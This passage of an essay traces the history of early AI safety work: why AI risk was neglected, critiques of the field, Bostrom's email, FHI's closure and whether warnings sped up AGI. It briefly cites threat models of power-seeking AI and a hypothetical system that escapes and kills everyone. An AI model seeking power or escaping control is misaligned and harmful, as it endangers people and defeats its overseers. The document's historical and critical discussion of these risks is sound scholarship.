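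Goertzel had made a similar point in 2010, when he objected that engineers would not pick a mind at random. Garfinkel's version came about a decade after Omohundro's paper, and a larger field would probably have produced it sooner. Burden et al. conclude that the case for catastrophe is still plausible after this scrutiny. They cite a report by Joe Carlsmith, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% and later raised it to more than 10%. Either figure would have justified far more work than anyone did before 2010, but neither supports Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

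Holden Karnofsky, who had turned the Singularity Institute down in 2012, explained why he had changed his mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a 2016 essay. He had come to think that no academic field, including computer science, had the expertise to settle how serious the danger from AI was, because the question mixed technical and social problems and had little to do with anything researchers needed to solve soon. He was surprised that such an important subject had received so little attention. In 2011 he had taken the silence of famous AI researchers as a sign that the danger was not serious, but if the question belonged to nobody's field, their silence was much weaker evidence. By 2016 Karnofsky was no longer neutral, since his organisation had begun to fund the work, and he has since joined Anthropic.

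### The habits of AI researchers

In a 2023 *New Scientist* article, David Krueger places more of the blame on AI researchers, whose lack of concern he traces to culture and history. He opens with a White House press conference at which the press secretary could not help laughing at a question about whether AI might kill everyone. Krueger works on AI safety, so he has an interest in the subject, but he also watched his colleagues' attitudes from inside machine learning for ten years.

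Stuart Russell's experience supports this view. Although he co-wrote the standard AI textbook, some machine-learning researchers dismissed him as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the older approaches that their own methods were replacing. A lack of credentials therefore can't explain their reaction.

Habit can't be the whole explanation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both played down the danger, began to warn about it in 2023, after language models had improved much faster than they expected. That May, they and hundreds of others signed a statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the few months before, the evidence had changed much more than their colleagues' habits had. However, once two such famous researchers had signed, others could sign with less risk to their reputations, which is how one would expect a taboo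 to weaken.

Sandberg recalls that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI had none of these when it began. The preference is sensible for most subjects because it protects funders from cranks, but it works against any subject so new that nobody has a track record in it.

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the reluctance much further back, arguing that human extinction by natural causes is a recent idea. Until about 1800, most scientists did not accept that any species could die out, and religious beliefs about the end of the world usually included survivors or an afterlife. In the 1980s, many geologists still thought that mass extinctions might be an illusion caused by gaps in the fossil record. They changed their minds after other scientists identified the crater of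 the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs.

Physicists who feared nuclear war began from a stronger position. Scientists who had built the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and could point to two destroyed cities. AI researchers had no comparable disaster to point to, and hardly any well-known member of their field campaigned about the risks of AI before Russell.

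### A field that deserved suspicion

Some critics think the early field got about as much respect as it deserved. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority). They point out that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

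Gebru and Torres also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can establish that AGI is safe. Engineers can test a bridge or a drug because they know what it is for, but a machine meant to do anything has no defined set of uses to test against. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead, and think the pursuit of AGI is already harming people by concentrating power and exploiting workers.

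"The TESCREAL Bundle" describes real social connections, since the field grew out of transhumanist mailing lists. The link it draws to eugenics is weaker, because the early writers on AI safety were arguing about what goals a machine would have, which has nothing to do with human breeding. James Hughes, a former executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh criticized the TESCREAL acronym in 2023, when it was already spreading. They argued that it turned a collection of people who disagreed with one another into something like a conspiracy, and that it ignored left-wing transhumanists altogether.

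Most people could not check the arguments about superintelligence for themselves, so it was reasonable for them to consider who was making them and what else those people believed. The arguments could still be sound regardless of who made them.

Critics gained new material in January 2023, when a 1996 email by Bostrom became public. Ough (2025) writes in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Torres found the email, which Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list when he was 23. Bostrom had written, in a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear such a statement. When he learned that the email was about to come out, he published it himself with an apology. He repudiated it completely and blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive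 capacity. He added that the question of genetic causes was outside his expertise.

Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that a form of eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some people at FHI also disapproved of the apology. Oxford suspended and investigated Bostrom, then told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

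Oxford closed FHI the following April. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The timing partly supports this, since Oxford had already frozen the institute's hiring in late 2020. The email also cannot explain the neglect before 2010, when few people outside the mailing list could have known about it. It is evidence about the tone of a forum where several founders of the field developed their ideas.

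Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, attacks a wider group in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology billionaires use stories about superintelligence and space colonies to present their companies' growth as humanity's salvation, and that the science behind these stories is poor. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) calls the book a hostile and ideological pamphlet. Ćirković objects most to its treatment of existential risk, arguing that any future Becker might prefer also depends on humanity surviving.

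Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, is defending his own field, but he rejects much of the alarm about AI, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as "doomsterism". He argues that more advanced forms of life do not necessarily wipe out older ones, and that birds and lizards are still doing well alongside mammals. Krueger draws the opposite conclusion from the history of life, arguing that human intelligence allowed people to outcompete other species for resources and drive many of them to extinction. Ćirković has shown that extinction is not inevitable, but Krueger's example is closer to the case of AI because it concerns a sudden advantage in intelligence.

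Criticism has also come from Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, and her co-author Luke Kemp. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that what they call the "Techno-Utopian Approach" dominates the study of existential risk but rests on values that most people don't share. They also consider it undemocratic, because it suits the interests of elites who are adding to the danger. When they released a first version in 2021, they reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it, partly for fear of losing funding.

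The values they object to are clear in a calculation by Bostrom that Beard and Torres describe. If the local supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars and each can support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there in every century. Anyone who counts all those possible lives has a reason to rank a tiny reduction in extinction risk above almost any help for people alive now.

Concern about AI doesn't require this calculation, and Beckstead's defence of small probabilities counted only people already alive. But Cremer and Kemp's question about who should decide which risks humanity takes is still a good one, and it applies to people who warned about AI as well as those who built it.

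Gebru and others who study the harms of existing systems often treat the fear of runaway machines as a distraction from what companies are doing. Krueger's article gives a reason to think the two problems overlap. He writes that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone. If 100 companies each took such a risk independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Stopping companies from taking such risks therefore requires dealing with their power as well as the machines.

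### Who writes the history?

Participants have written much of the history of early AI safety. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone wrote their account as researchers in the field and ended it with a call for more work. Sandberg spent 18 years at FHI. Beard works on existential risk at Cambridge, and Torres was a longtermist before becoming one of the movement's best-known critics. Ough, a journalist, clearly likes the people at FHI but also printed the case against them. The magazine *Asterisk* ran a shorter version of his account and discloses there that it receives money from Coefficient Giving.

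Burden et al. divide the subject's history into a speculative period before 2000, a more formal one that ended with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the period of experiments that followed. This makes the early neglect look like a normal stage in the growth of a science. Beard and Torres instead divide the study of existential risk by its values. They describe a first wave that grew out of transhumanism, a second connected with effective altruism, and a third that pays more attention to global systems and less to ethics. Burden et al. date the Singularity Institute's change of name to 2012 instead of 2013, and Beard and Torres say Yudkowsky founded it in 2005 instead of 2000.

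Beard and Torres also offer an explanation of why transhumanists were among the first to worry. Transhumanists wanted the technologies that might destroy humanity, such as superintelligence and nanotechnology, so they spent years thinking about what those technologies could do. While studying the benefits, they gradually noticed the dangers. This fits Yudkowsky's change of mind well. It also helps explain why so few others took part, since people with no hopes for superintelligence had little reason to think about it.

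Scholars outside the field have been more interested in its ideas than in whether its warnings were right. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studies mainly American writing since the 1960s on superintelligence, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead). Her title borrows from an essay Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager. She finds three ideas of how humanity might give way to something greater, and traces each to a different liberal view of how people shape history. *Cosmos-politanism*, a history of transhumanist ideas about global order, adds that philosophers at leading universities, especially Oxford, have helped give transhumanism scholarly standing over the past three decades. FHI's respectability therefore benefited transhumanists as well as the study of AI risk.

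*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, appeared in the same journal as Gebru and Torres's paper. It describes how people who share a concern about AI risk recruit newcomers and produce knowledge together through online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. For example, a computer science student might read *Superintelligence* in a student group, join an AI company, and only later realise how much one community had shaped their career.

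Some of these methods date from the years of neglect, when the Singularity Institute recruited through LessWrong and universities offered almost no way into the subject. These habits look different now that the community has billions of dollars and members throughout the industry. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers avoided some of academia's faults but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. The early field would have benefited from one of those strengths, peer review by sceptics.

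AI safety could therefore have too much influence now even if it once had too little. Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that received large sums from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022, shortly before his business collapsed in fraud. Their findings can't show that donors were right to ignore a few researchers in 2005.

### Did the warnings speed up AI?

The early writers who persuaded people that superintelligence was possible may also have persuaded some of them to try to build it. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. They wanted to meet Peter Thiel, one of the summit's backers, because few investors would consider a company that aimed to build AGI. According to the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Thiel's fund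 later invested about £1.4 million in DeepMind.

Jaan Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, and Hassabis gave a talk at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed Elon Musk, another early investor. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. Some of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round.

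In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing one of his company's fiercest critics, but others have suggested something similar. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits the writings of AI "doomers" with inspiring Altman to found OpenAI, and Ough wonders whether Altman would have been less aware of AGI's power if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

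Thiel later regretted some of the connection. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, that Thiel warned Altman in November 2023 that Yudkowsky had convinced half of OpenAI's staff of his ideas. The board dismissed Altman shortly afterwards, though he returned within days.

It is much harder to say how much the warnings changed when AGI might arrive. The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 came from Hinton's group in Toronto, which had nothing to do with the Singularity Institute. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Both relied on chips from a company that made its money from video games. All this would probably have happened without Yudkowsky or Bostrom. They are more likely to have affected when well-funded companies made AGI their explicit aim and began racing one another to build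 it.

DeepMind might also have found another investor. Hassabis was a successful game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, and £1.4 million is not an enormous sum. A refusal from Thiel could still have delayed the company, because few others at the time would have funded work towards its aim. The resulting delay to AI as a whole could have been a few months or several years, and nobody has produced a good estimate.

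Even if the warnings did speed up AI, they may have left humanity better prepared, provided they brought serious safety research forward by more than they brought AGI forward. If they brought AGI forward by two years and safety research by five, for example, researchers would have three more years to prepare. With the figures reversed, they would have three fewer. Ough thinks that without FHI the world would still have taken up AI governance, but later and with fewer trained people. Bostrom himself says it is too early to tell whether the institute did good or harm.

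If attention speeds up AI, the neglect may have done more harm in some years than in others. A donor who gave the Singularity Institute $30 million in 2000 would have paid for an attempt to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. By 2005, after Yudkowsky had changed his mind, the same gift could have paid for research on how to make one safe.
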